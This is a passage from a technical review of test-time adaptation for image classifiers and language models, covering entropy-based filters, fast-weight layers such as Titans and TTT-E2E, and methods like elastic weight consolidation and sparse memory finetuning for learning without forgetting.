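| One image per batch | 29.9 | 48.9 | 46.3 | 56.6 | 64.4 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 64.9 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 53.4 | 73.9 |

SAR's safeguards matter little in the easy first row and more in the next three. On Waterbirds, all three methods that rely on entropy alone lowered accuracy on the worst group, and only DeYO raised it. But DeYO was not reliably stable. With a ResNet-50, one image per batch and heavy fog, it averaged 20.7%, compared with 33.6% without adaptation. Its results had a spread of 26.8 points between runs, so some runs presumably collapsed.

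### DualTTA's objection

In *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues argued that DeYO learns from too few images and still picks many of the wrong ones. By their count, it adapts to about 14% of ImageNet-C images, and only 60% to 70% of the images it selected in their tests gave beneficial updates. They also pointed out that some objects are recognisable by texture or fine detail, so a test based on shape can give the wrong result for them.

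Their alternative, DualTTA, adds a check that does the opposite of shuffling. It randomly alters the mean and spread of the signals in an early or middle layer, which changes the image's style but should preserve its content. If a prediction stays the same after the style change but not after shuffling, DualTTA treats it as likely correct and lowers its entropy. If the reverse is true, DualTTA treats the prediction as likely incorrect and raises its entropy to weaken the model's confidence in it. DualTTA does not use the remaining images in the update.

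The next table gives their figures for ImageNet-C. An update goes in the right direction if it strengthens a correct prediction or weakens an incorrect one. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Method | Images used | Right direction | Wrong direction | Right, as a share of images used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 11.7% | 7.0% | 4.7% | 60% |
| SAR | 13.1% | 8.2% | 4.9% | 63% |
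| DeYO | 13.7% | 9.2% | 4.5% | 67% |
| DualTTA | 25.8% | 19.8% | 6.0% | 77% |

DualTTA uses nearly twice as many images as DeYO and chooses them more accurately, but it makes more wrong updates in total because it makes so many more updates. On Office-Home, a set of images of household objects in four visual styles, it chose more accurately and also made fewer wrong updates, on 9.0% of all images compared with 11.8% for DeYO.

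But "beneficial" in this argument means only that the prediction matched the label. Nguyen Phuong and colleagues did not measure whether each update improved the model, and evidence from DeYO suggests that correct predictions and helpful updates don't always coincide. On photographs with heavy Gaussian noise, Lee and colleagues found that the model had correctly classified only 49.1% of the images DeYO selected before adapting to them. Yet DeYO raised accuracy on all the images from about 15% to 35.6%. When mistakes are spread over many classes, their effects on the shared scales and shifts may partly cancel. On Waterbirds, the mistakes lean the same way, and filters based on entropy harm the model.

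The accuracy results are also mixed. On ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, DualTTA scored 44.5%, EATA 41.9% and DeYO 41.3%. With a different kind of normalisation in the same network, EATA won by 45.4% to 41.8%. Lee and colleagues had reported 48.6% for DeYO in their own similar test, but the set-ups must have differed, because the unadapted model scored 18.0% in their paper and 0.8% in the later one. On Office-Home, DualTTA scored 61.5% and Tent, which has no filter, scored 61.1%. EATA scored 52.3%, which was worse than not adapting. Removing the updates that weaken likely mistakes lowered DualTTA's accuracy by 0.4 to 1.5 points on three datasets, so this half of the method helps only modestly. DualTTA addresses the complaint about unused data, but its advantage over well-tuned rivals is less certain.

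### Filters in 2025 and 2026

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) uses the two conditions of DeYO's filter unchanged. Other researchers have recently questioned whether a gate should be a single yes-or-no decision.

Which images a method selects depends on when it tests them. An image whose entropy is above the threshold can fall below it once the model has updated, so *POEM* (2025) updates the model on the images below the threshold, tests the same batch again, and repeats until the selection stops changing or a set number of rounds has passed.

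*Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) limits how much each image can change the model instead of admitting some images and rejecting others. It does this by clipping each image's gradient, or shrinking any gradient longer than a set length. Applied to Tent, clipping gave consistently larger gains in accuracy than filtering by entropy. In the paper's results, an image's entropy correlated only weakly with the size of its gradient. This is unsurprising given the two-class formula above, because entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5, where the slope is zero, and the slope is steepest at about 0.82. An entropy filter can therefore reject images that would barely have changed the model and admit some that change it a lot.

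*Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows that images belonging to none of the known classes overlap in entropy with ordinary images, so no entropy threshold separates the two groups cleanly. Its method compares each image's internal features with the average features of each class in the training data, and adapts only to images close to one of those averages.

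Tests under a wider range of conditions also suggest that the benefits are less uniform. Guha Majumdar and Saha applied 15 corruptions at five severities to the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. Averaged over all 75 conditions, Tent improved accuracy by 13.3 points. Replacing the normalisation statistics without any gradient steps improved it by 12.2 points, so most of the gain on this benchmark did not come from gradient-based learning. Each method they tried did worse than no adaptation in six or seven conditions. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or blur, where the original model was already at least 90% accurate.

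They also concluded that EATA's filter left the method almost inactive, because its results differed by only 0.09 points on average from those of the method without gradient steps. Their settings probably explain this. They used a redundancy threshold of 0.05, which Niu and colleagues had chosen for 1,000 classes. With ten classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 0.32 to an even running average, so the filter would reject it. For CIFAR-10, Niu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 and a penalty 2,000 times weaker than the one in this test.

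The choice of network matters too. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao, 2026) tested a vision transformer on heavily corrupted pictures in 100 classes. It scored 61.6% without adaptation, 61.2% with Tent, 61.3% with SAR and 61.6% with EATA. PEA, a 2026 method that aligns statistics of the network's internal features instead of lowering entropy, reached 75.7%. On ImageNet-C, the entropy methods raised accuracy from 55.5% to 58.8% for Tent, 60.7% for EATA and 62.7% for SAR. FOA, which combines entropy with feature statistics, did best there at 66.1%, so confidence alone no longer gives the strongest results on either benchmark.

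### Keeping the changes or starting afresh

A method can keep its changes from one batch to the next or discard them after each batch. Tent, EATA, SAR and most of their successors keep them. Niu and colleagues tested several schedules on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The table shows each schedule's error rate, averaged over the 15 kinds of corruption.

| Method | When the parameters reset | Average error |
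|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 82.0% |
| New normalisation statistics only | No gradient steps | 66.5% |
| Tent | After each batch | 69.4% |
| Tent | After each kind of corruption | 57.4% |
| EATA | After each kind of corruption | 52.2% |
| EATA | Never | 52.0% |

Resetting the model after each batch stops a bad batch from affecting later ones, but it removed all the benefit of Tent's gradient steps. One step on 64 images was worse than none. Tent improved only after accumulating many small steps, and it collapsed after too many. EATA could run without resets, but it gained almost nothing by carrying changes over from one kind of corruption to the next.

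*RDumb++* (2026) reports that EATA's filters slow collapse but still fail on longer streams in which the corruption changes rapidly. An earlier method, RDumb, makes EATA much more stable by adding a reset, typically every 1,000 steps. However, a fixed schedule may discard useful changes too early or reset the model only after it has collapsed. RDumb++ therefore makes its adaptation depend on drift in the data.

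Sabour and colleagues reset after every batch but lose little by it, because most of the learning happens in advance. Their method, Drift-TTA, trains LoRA adapters on corrupted images to move the network's internal signals back towards those for cleaner versions. In use, the adapters stay fixed, and the method adjusts only one strength setting per adapter, or 36 numbers for the vision transformer. For each batch, it starts with every setting at 1 and takes a few gradient steps to lower the entropy before the model makes its predictions.

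On the test with 100 classes, this raised the vision transformer's accuracy from 61.6% to 74.9%, or to 78.2% when the adapters had also trained on clean images. With CLIP, a model that matches images to text, accuracy rose from 35.8% to at least 47.4%. TPT, which also resets after each image but lacks this prior training, reached 36.1%, and BITTA, which accumulates changes, reached 42.6%. These figures come from a single run of each experiment. Drift-TTA also had an advantage over its rivals, because its adapters had already trained on the 14 kinds of corruption not under test. On ImageNet-C, its accuracy was 60.7% at best, below SAR and FOA. Its success therefore depends on developers roughly anticipating what will go wrong, although adaptation during use was supposed to reduce this reliance on prepared training data.

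## How do language models choose what to absorb as they read?

Unlike a deployed image classifier, a language model can check each prediction against the next token in the text, so it can keep training while it reads. The simplest way to do this is an old method called dynamic evaluation. The model predicts a token, receives the real one, and takes a gradient step on the loss before moving on. It learns from everything it reads and has no way to select which passages to learn from. Later methods changed which weights learn, which loss they learn from, and which parts of the text they use.

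### Why dynamic evaluation needs preparation

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, tested the idea on a small transformer, the standard design for language models, after removing its attention layers. Attention lets a model look back directly at earlier tokens. Without it, the model's only input was the current token, and any information about the earlier text had to come from its gradient steps. With ordinary trained weights as the starting point, dynamic evaluation predicted only slightly better than the same model with no updates. When the researchers trained the starting weights for these updates, the same procedure did almost as well as a model with full attention.

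Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss without further changes, but dynamic evaluation changes the weights before using them. Tandon and colleagues removed this mismatch with meta-learning, which trains a model to learn well. An inner loop takes gradient steps on one text, as the model would in use. An outer loop then adjusts the starting weights to lower the loss measured during those steps.

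For example, suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its loss is w² on contracts and 0.1 × (w − 11)² on recipes. It takes one gradient step on each document, with a learning rate of 0.5, always starting from the same weight.

| Starting weight | Average loss before the step | Contracts, after | Recipes, after | Average loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 5.5 | 0 | 8.1 | 4.05 |
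| 11 (meta-learning) | 60.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One learning step reaches the best weight for contracts from any starting point, but covers only a tenth of the distance to the best weight for recipes. The best starting weight is therefore the one that suits recipes, although it looks very poor before any learning.

### Test-time training layers

Researchers have also built the learning into individual layers. A test-time training layer contains a small network made of fast weights. Tandon and colleagues describe the basic procedure.

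1. Three fixed grids of numbers convert the signals for each token into a key, a value and a query.
2. The small network tries to produce the value from the key. Its loss is the squared distance between its output and the value.
3. A gradient step on this loss changes the fast weights.
4. The layer feeds the query to the updated network and passes the output to the rest of the model.

The loss in step 2 is a reconstruction loss, which measures how badly the small network recalls a pairing, not how improbable the token was. If the small network is a single grid of numbers, the procedure becomes the lookup-table correction described earlier. The three fixed grids come from ordinary training and determine what each key and value contain, so they already influence what the layer absorbs.

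Updating after every token is slow because each update has to wait for the one before. *Test-Time Training Done Right* reports that many layers that update every 16 or 64 tokens still often use less than 5% of a chip's computing capacity. Newer methods usually update once per chunk of several hundred tokens or more.

### The three gates in Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, made the size of the step depend on the token. Their memory is a small network, M, which each token x changes according to two formulas:

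S_t = η_t × S_(t−1) − θ_t × ∇ℓ(M_(t−1); x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) × M_(t−1) + S_t

Here ℓ is the reconstruction loss and ∇ℓ is its gradient, or slope, which Behrouz and colleagues call the surprise in Titans. S is the update that the model applies to the memory. The gates θ, η and α vary with the input. θ sets how much of the new gradient enters the update. η sets how much of the previous update carries over, and should be near 0 when the subject changes and near 1 when a token is closely related to those before it. α sets how much of the old memory to erase, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1.

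Suppose the memory is a single number M that starts at 0, and its loss is (M − value)². The first token has a value of 10, so the slope is −20. With θ at 0.1, S becomes 2 and the memory moves to 2. The second token has a value of 2, which the memory already returns, so the slope is zero. The other two gates then determine the memory's next value.

| η | α | S | Memory after the second token |
|---|---|---|---|
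| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Behrouz and colleagues added the carry-over because the slope can become tiny after a few surprising tokens, and the memory would then miss what follows. They compare this to a person who stays attentive for a while after a surprise. The analogy is loose, because in the second row of the table the carry-over moves the memory further towards 10, which reinforces the first token and adds nothing about the second.

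The Titans architecture has a memory that learns in an inner loop, while an outer loop trains the rest of the model. No one writes a rule for what the memory should store. In one version, attention processes each segment of text before the memory learns from the result. Behrouz and colleagues argue that this helps the memory store only what is useful, since storing every token would overload it.

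The Titans paper reported that models of up to 760 million parameters performed better than transformers with the same context window. It also reported that Titans could find facts in texts of more than two million tokens. According to *Titans Revisited* (2025), these results are difficult to reproduce because the original paper came without code and did not fully specify several design choices.

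### TTT-E2E: learning from the next token

Tandon and colleagues argued that a layer's own reconstruction loss is the wrong target, because the model's real task is to predict the next token. Their full method, TTT-E2E ("end-to-end"), starts from meta-learned weights and takes gradient steps on the whole model's next-token loss. It brings back attention, but only over roughly the last 8,000 tokens, so information from earlier tokens must be stored in the weights.

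The method changes only the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the layers that process each token separately) in the last quarter of the model's blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed to protect what the model learned in its original training. The model takes one gradient step per 1,000 tokens. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers provided too little storage for the method to keep pace with full attention as texts grew longer. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve worked about as well.

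The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. On books, TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, where it also ran 2.7 times faster. Most of the reduction in loss came from the earlier tokens in each text.

The results were very different in a test of exact recall, where the researchers hid a pass key in a long text and asked the model for it. The table shows how often three models succeeded, with an added row for the share of the text that fits inside the attention window.

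| Length of text (tokens) | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Limited attention, no updates | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| TTT-E2E | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
| Share of text inside the window | 100% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |

TTT-E2E found the key about as often as the key would fall inside the window by chance, so the gradient steps seem to have stored almost none of the older keys. The loss may explain this, since a random number in the middle of an unrelated text doesn't help predict the sentences after it, while the text's style and subject help with all of them. Tandon and colleagues compare their method to a student who forgets a lecturer's words but keeps the intuition. The method is therefore well suited to reading novels but not to remembering a phone number for a user.

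TTT-E2E has no gate to choose which batches it learns from. Tandon and colleagues suggest that a model could instead train on its own filtered or rephrased version of what it has just read, which might keep out spurious material. They leave this for future work.

### In-Place TTT: adding the ability to an existing model

TTT-E2E has to prepare a model for updates from the start of training. In *In-Place Test-Time Training*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sought to give existing models the ability to update as they read. Their method turns the last grid of numbers in an MLP into fast weights and leaves the attention layers unchanged. The model processes a chunk of text with the current grid, updates the grid, and moves to the next chunk. Chunks of 512 or 1,024 tokens worked best.

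The target for each update includes information about the tokens that come next. Suppose a document mentions "Harlow Street". A reconstruction target would associate "Harlow" with itself, which doesn't help the model predict what follows the word when it appears again. A next-token target associates "Harlow" with "Street", so the model becomes more likely to predict "Street" the next time. Feng and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that the next-token target raises the score of the correct word and barely affects the others, while the reconstruction target does almost nothing for the correct word. In practice, training determines which mixture of nearby future tokens the target contains.

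The update itself is

new grid = old grid + η × (targets × signals)

where η is now simply a learning rate, the signals are the inputs to the grid, and the multiplication adds up the contributions of all the tokens in the chunk. The change does not depend on how well the old grid already predicted the targets. In Titans, a pairing that the memory already recalls perfectly has a slope of zero. In-Place TTT adds a pairing again whether or not it is news, so what the grid absorbs depends entirely on what training has taught the model to put into the signals and targets. The simpler rule has a practical advantage, since a computer can work out the changes for many chunks at once.

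Feng and colleagues gave the same further training, on about 35 billion tokens, to two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, an openly available model with 4 billion parameters. Only one copy had fast weights. They then tested both on RULER, a set of tasks that require finding and using information in long texts.

| Length of text (tokens) | Without fast weights | In-Place TTT | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
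| 4K | 96.6% | 96.1% | −0.5 |
| 8K | 94.1% | 95.6% | +1.5 |
| 16K | 92.1% | 92.7% | +0.6 |
| 32K | 88.7% | 89.3% | +0.6 |
| 64K | 74.3% | 78.7% | +4.4 |
| 128K | 74.8% | 77.0% | +2.2 |
| 256K | 41.7% | 43.9% | +2.2 |

The gains are modest but fairly consistent, and two larger models also improved at every length tested. The gains were bigger when the researchers trained 4-billion-parameter models from scratch. With full attention, the score on texts of 16,000 tokens rose from 6.6% to 20.0%, though these models had trained only on texts half that long. Scores on tests of common sense and general knowledge rose or fell by about a point or less.

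In these experiments, full attention remained available, so the fast weights only had to supplement it. In TTT-E2E, the weights had to replace attention beyond the window, which is much harder.

### Most updates last for one document

In-Place TTT restores the original weight matrix at the end of each document, so information from one document cannot leak into the next. *Test-Time Training Done Right* likewise describes fast weights as temporary memories of the current sequence. These methods use weights to store information that could also be kept in the context or in a set of notes.

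As with the image classifiers, resetting keeps a bad input from affecting later ones, and developers don't have to detect that anything went wrong. But a model that read a company's manual on Monday has to read it again on Tuesday. Making changes that last beyond a session is a different problem, covered in the next section.

### PonderTTT: updating only on difficult chunks

The methods described so far take a gradient step on every chunk, even if some steps are small. Sim (2025), in *When to Ponder*, proposed a gate called PonderTTT that skips some chunks. It computes the reconstruction loss of a test-time training layer on each chunk of 512 tokens. If the loss exceeds a threshold, the layer takes a gradient step. Otherwise the layer keeps its current weights, which saves the computation of an update.

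The threshold moves so that the layer updates on a chosen share of chunks, which was half in Sim's experiments. A few early chunks set its initial value. After that, two formulas adjust it:

new rate = 0.9 × old rate + 0.1 × decision

new threshold = old threshold × (1 + 0.1 × (old rate − 0.5))

The decision is 1 for an update and 0 for a skip, and the rate is a running average of recent decisions. Suppose the rate starts at 0.5 and the threshold at 0.65, and four chunks arrive with losses of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 1.3.

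| Chunk | Loss | Threshold | Decision | Rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.650 | Skip | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.650 | Update | 0.505 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.647 | Skip | 0.455 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.647 | Update | 0.509 |

The layer updates on two chunks out of four, and the threshold hardly moves. If every chunk had a loss above the threshold, the threshold would rise by up to 5% each time until some chunks fell below it. The gate therefore compares each chunk with recent ones. Its target is to update on half the chunks in any text, whether the text is easy for the model or entirely new to it, so it never treats a whole document as worth learning from or ignoring.

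Sim tested the gate on Python code with four sizes of GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. The comparison included an oracle that used the correct answers to pick the half of the chunks where an update would lower the prediction loss most. The figures are average losses, so lower is better.

| Model size (parameters) | Never update | Random half | PonderTTT | Oracle's half | Always update |
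|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.324 | 2.017 | 1.977 | 1.935 | 1.716 |
| 355 million | 1.909 | 1.714 | 1.697 | 1.653 | 1.525 |
| 774 million | 2.005 | 1.698 | 1.656 | 1.580 | 1.403 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.875 | 1.625 | 1.576 | 1.518 | 1.384 |

Sim's main result is that the gate recovers 82% to 89% of the oracle's gain over never updating, but choosing chunks at random recovers 70% to 79%. The gate's loss is only 1% to 3% lower than that of random choice. Sim also writes that the gate recovers most of the oracle's gain over random choice, but according to the paper's table it recovers 28% to 49%. The gate agreed with the oracle on 57% to 60% of chunks, compared with about 52% for random choice. The gate did better against random choice on programming languages missing from its training, with a loss up to 16% lower for Java.

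The oracle scores each chunk separately, even though an early update changes the model that processes later chunks, so Sim warns that it is not a strict upper bound. All the results come from single runs on existing text. When a model is writing, the gate can decide only once a chunk is complete, so its decision affects only the tokens that follow.

The last column of the table shows that updating on every chunk beat both the gate and the oracle at all four sizes, so skipping chunks did not protect the model from harmful text. Skipping cut the layer's arithmetic by a third, but running times hardly changed because the chip spent most of its time waiting for data.

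Sim also tested scrambled code, with the tokens of each sequence in random order. The loss without updates rose to 6.38, and the gated updates reduced it by only 0.8%, compared with 14.9% on normal code. Like the mislabelled photographs discussed earlier, scrambled code has a high loss but offers almost nothing to learn.

### A gate that training sets

Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, let training determine when a model should use its fast memory. Their memory has 262,144 slots, and each token reads only the eight slots whose keys match it best. For each token, the model also computes a gate, g, between 0 and 1. The layer's output is

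g × (value from memory) + (1 − g) × (value computed from the current token)

The model relies on what it has stored from the text when the gate g is near 1, and on its ordinary weights when g is near 0. The gate also multiplies the loss that the memory learns from, so it controls writing as well as reading. Suppose a token reads a single slot that holds 2, no other token uses that slot, and the target value is 10. A gate of 0.9 changes the slot to 9.2, while a gate of 0.1 changes it only to 2.8.

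To find out what the gate had learned, Zhao and Jones gave one model the Wikipedia article on their employer, Sakana AI, which was not in its training data. In a lower layer, the gate stayed high for almost every token. In a higher layer, it rose sharply at rare names such as "David Ha" and "Llion Jones" and stayed lower elsewhere. Although the test covered only one article, this pattern makes sense, because ordinary weights can handle grammar but can't supply the name of an unfamiliar founder.

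The gate learns to use the memory only if doing so helps during training. When Zhao and Jones added the memory to models with full attention, the gates settled near zero because attention could already find anything in the text. The models used the memory more when the researchers restricted attention to the latest 512 tokens for 90% of training.

The models were small, with about 112 million parameters before the memory was added, and they trained on texts of 4,000 tokens. In tests that hid five six-digit numbers in a text and asked for one of them, models without full attention often scored below 10% after one reading. Many scored above 50% after a second reading and above 70% after further readings. The memory also worked on texts of 128,000 tokens. Adding it slowed training to about a third of its usual speed, which Zhao and Jones attribute mainly to software not yet optimised for it.

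They also tried leaving the memory in place while a model read 4 million tokens from each of six fields in turn, including law, medicine and philosophy. The model's predictions improved in each field after it read about that field, but the gains often disappeared as it moved on to others, apparently because new material had replaced the old. Although the gate had learned what to write to memory, its training hadn't taught it which material to protect for months or years.

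### Training on the relevant passages

Rare names and difficult chunks may have nothing to do with what a user wants to know. In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of training text matters, using Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on LongBench-v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents. The model answered 40.4% of the questions correctly with no training on the documents, and 38.9% after training on random passages from each one. After training on a similar amount of text that GPT-5.5 had picked out as evidence, it answered 45.9% correctly. GPT-5.5 had the correct answers when it chose the passages, so the last figure shows what good selection could achieve, not what a model could manage unaided.

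Their own method asks the model to make the selection:

1. The model reads the document and the question, and copies out up to eight passages that seem likely to help with the answer.
2. A fresh copy of the model takes 16 gradient steps on those passages, with the ordinary next-token loss and a LoRA adapter.
3. The updated copy reads the whole document again and answers the question.
4. The system discards the copy and begins the next question with the original weights.

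If step 1 produces no valid passages, the method uses random ones instead. The next table compares ways of choosing the training text, for shorter and longer documents in LongBench-v2.

| Text used for training | Under 64K tokens | 64K to 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 30.7% |
| Random passages | 43.6% | 34.2% |
| Whole document | 45.1% | 32.6% |
| Most surprising passages | 46.7% | 31.9% |
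| Passages where the model was least certain | 45.1% | 33.0% |
| Passages the model selected | 47.7% | 35.3% |

Selecting passages by surprise or uncertainty did worse than selecting them at random in the longer documents. Zhu and colleagues point out that formatting or unusual names can make a passage hard to predict, regardless of the question. The model's own selection did best in both columns, but it beat random selection by only 1.1 points on the longer documents and no training by only 1 point on the shorter ones. On a second benchmark, LongBench-Pro, the same model gained 1.1 and 0.4 points over no training, and two other forms of test-time training did slightly better on the shorter documents. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older model, gained 1.5 to 2.3 points across the two benchmarks.

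The method needs the question before learning starts. It suits a user who uploads a contract and asks about one clause. An assistant could not use it to decide what to retain from a day's conversations, because nobody knows tomorrow's questions yet.

### When longer texts cancel the benefit

*Exploring The Effectiveness of Test Time Learning In LLMs for Long Contexts* found that updating models during use reliably helped with short texts, but that the benefit stalled or turned into a loss as texts grew from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The models largely kept their earlier knowledge, so forgetting was not the main cause. The paper attributes the problem to weighting every token equally. In a long text with little useful material, most of each gradient step comes from tokens that don't matter.

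The proposed remedy estimates how relevant each token is and weights its loss accordingly. CaMeLS, a 2023 method, also learns a weight for each token. In the long-text experiments, weighting restored the benefit of the updates but made the model less stable. A step that concentrates on a few important tokens can also disturb more of what the model already knew, which is the familiar conflict between plasticity and stability.

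Length alone does not explain the losses. Feng and colleagues found gains on the same RULER benchmark at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, and Zhu and colleagues found that even random passages helped one model with its longer documents. Feng's models had trained on billions of tokens with the update rule in place, which may be why they could update on every chunk without being overwhelmed by irrelevant text.

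### Prediction and truth

Every gate and update rule in this section is designed to improve prediction, recall or relevance, and a false statement can score well on all three. Suppose a long company memo gives the wrong address for an office twelve times, and the address is a single token. A model that has not stored the address gives it a probability of 0.01 each time, for a loss of 4.61. If the model stores it after the first mention and then gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss at each later mention is 0.11. Storing the error lowers the loss by 4.5 at each of the other eleven mentions, or about 50 in total.

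If the memo's last line corrects the address, storing the correction doesn't improve the model's predictions, because there is no more text to predict. Meta-learning could teach a model to favour corrections if its training texts usually went on to use the corrected version. Even then, the model would be learning which statements later text tends to repeat, and a memo that kept using the old address after correcting it would teach the model to favour the old one.

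Selecting relevant passages does not solve this problem either. The method of Zhu and colleagues would select a forged paragraph that answers the user's question directly, and the model would then take gradient steps on it. Discarding the updated weights afterwards limits the error to one answer. A model that kept them would need evidence from outside the text about whether the claim is true.

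## How can a model learn something new and keep what it knows?

Most of the fast weights described above last for only one document. If a company wants its assistant to still know next month that an office has moved, the change must last, and each lasting change builds on the ones before it. Learning the new address can damage other answers even if the address is correct, as happened in the network with two weights. Researchers have tried to prevent this by holding important weights in place, changing very few weights, and keeping the model's outputs close to what they were.

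### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks. They compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. The penalty in EATA comes from EWC.

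The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose a network has learned task A and must now learn task B. The probability of a set of weights θ, given the data from both tasks, satisfies

log p(θ | A and B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, and the last term does not depend on the weights. The middle term therefore holds everything the network needs to preserve about task A. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on θ*, the weight's value after task A. The logarithm of a bell curve is a constant minus (θ − θ*)² divided by twice the variance. Writing F for 1 divided by the variance and reversing the signs gives the loss that EWC minimises:

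loss = loss on task B + sum over all weights of (λ/2) × F × (θ − θ*)²

Developers choose λ, which sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. F is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the loss on task A rises when the weight moves. Developers can estimate F by averaging the squares of ordinary gradients over examples from task A.

Take one weight with an old value of 0 and a new-task loss of ½(θ − 1)², so that task B alone would move it to 1. The total loss is ½(θ − 1)² + ½λFθ². Its slope is θ − 1 + λFθ, which is zero when

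θ = 1 / (1 + λF)

The weight moves only to 0.1 if it was important and λF is 9, but to 0.91 if it was unimportant and λF is 0.1. These values match the Kalman gain, P / (P + R), with P equal to 1/(λF) and R equal to 1. P measures uncertainty about the old value, so a more important weight is one whose old value is less uncertain.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. With ordinary gradient descent, the network quickly forgot the first task once training moved to the second. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved more of the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, it learned the new tasks and kept the old ones. In another test, a single network was trained on ten Atari games in sequence and scored up to one point per game, with a full point for reaching human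 level. Its total stayed below 1 without EWC, but with EWC it learned to play several games. The network also had some settings specific to each game and a component that identified which game it was playing. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on digit tasks, though it slightly impairs new learning.

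Because EWC uses a separate bell curve for each weight, it can miss a solution that fits both old and new inputs. This happens in the network with two weights. Its weights were both 1, it answered 2 for the input (1, 1), and it had to learn to answer 3 for (1, 0). Both weights are equally important to the old answer. With λF at 1 for each, EWC moves the first weight to 2 and leaves the second at 1. The network then outputs 2 for the new input and 3 for the old one, so both answers are wrong by 1. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both right, but EWC penalizes each weight's change separately, even though lowering the second weight would make up for raising the first. The full table of pairs described earlier would account for this, but it is impractical for a language model.

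### Sparse memory finetuning

Another way to avoid disturbing old knowledge is to write each new fact in a place that little else uses. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) does this with a 1.3-billion-parameter language model in which a memory layer replaces one of the MLPs. The layer has a million slots of 1,024 numbers each. For each token, the model reads only the few slots that match that token best, as in the memory of Zhao and Jones.

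Updating every slot that a new text reads still causes forgetting, because some of those slots help with grammar or other general matters. The method therefore looks for slots that are specific to the text:

1. It counts how often the current batch of text reads each slot.
2. It compares these counts with a record of which slots the model read in 1,000 batches of ordinary training text.
3. It gives each slot a score: the slot's share of all reads in the current batch × ln(1,001 / (background batches that read the slot + 1)).
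4. It takes a gradient step on the slots with the highest scores and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

Search engines use a similar formula to find the words that distinguish one document from others. Suppose the new fact is that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* was called Vienna. The table shows three invented slots.

| What the slot helps with | Share of current reads | Background batches that read it | Score |
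|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 2% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Television | 1% | 500 | 0.007 |
| This series | 0.5% | 9 | 0.023 |

The text reads the grammar slot most often, but the method never changes it, because every background batch reads it too.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, filling each batch with reworded versions of a single fact. Updating 500 slots per step, or 0.05% of the memory, worked best. They then tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. The model had learned the new facts at least as well as it did with LoRA or full fine-tuning, and its NaturalQuestions score fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning. A LoRA adapter applies to every input, so it can change unrelated answers.

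The comparison has some weaknesses. The ordinary model scored only about 0.14 out of 1, so the percentages are losses from a small base. The methods also used different optimisers, the rules that turn slopes into steps. Lin and colleagues found that sparse updates forgot less even when all the methods used the same optimiser. Switching full fine-tuning and LoRA to the optimiser that suited sparse updates best made both forget less but learn fewer of the new facts.

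The choice of slots mattered most when the method updated very few of them. Ranking slots by raw counts caused more forgetting than ranking them by the full formula. Replacing the ordinary background text with the trivia questions also caused more forgetting, because the formula no longer protected general knowledge. A typical fact involved 100 to 500 slots, though updating 25 was enough for the model to answer the question about the cat.

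Most existing models have no memory layer. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added one to the half-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-0.5B and reported that the model learned new facts with minimal forgetting. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that looking up documents is the natural solution for plain facts today. They hope sparse updates will also help models learn skills such as coding, which are harder to look up, but have not tested this.

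### Staying close to the model's own answers

EWC and sparse finetuning limit changes to a model's weights, but users notice forgetting as a change in its answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that changes in the answers predict forgetting much better than changes in the weights.

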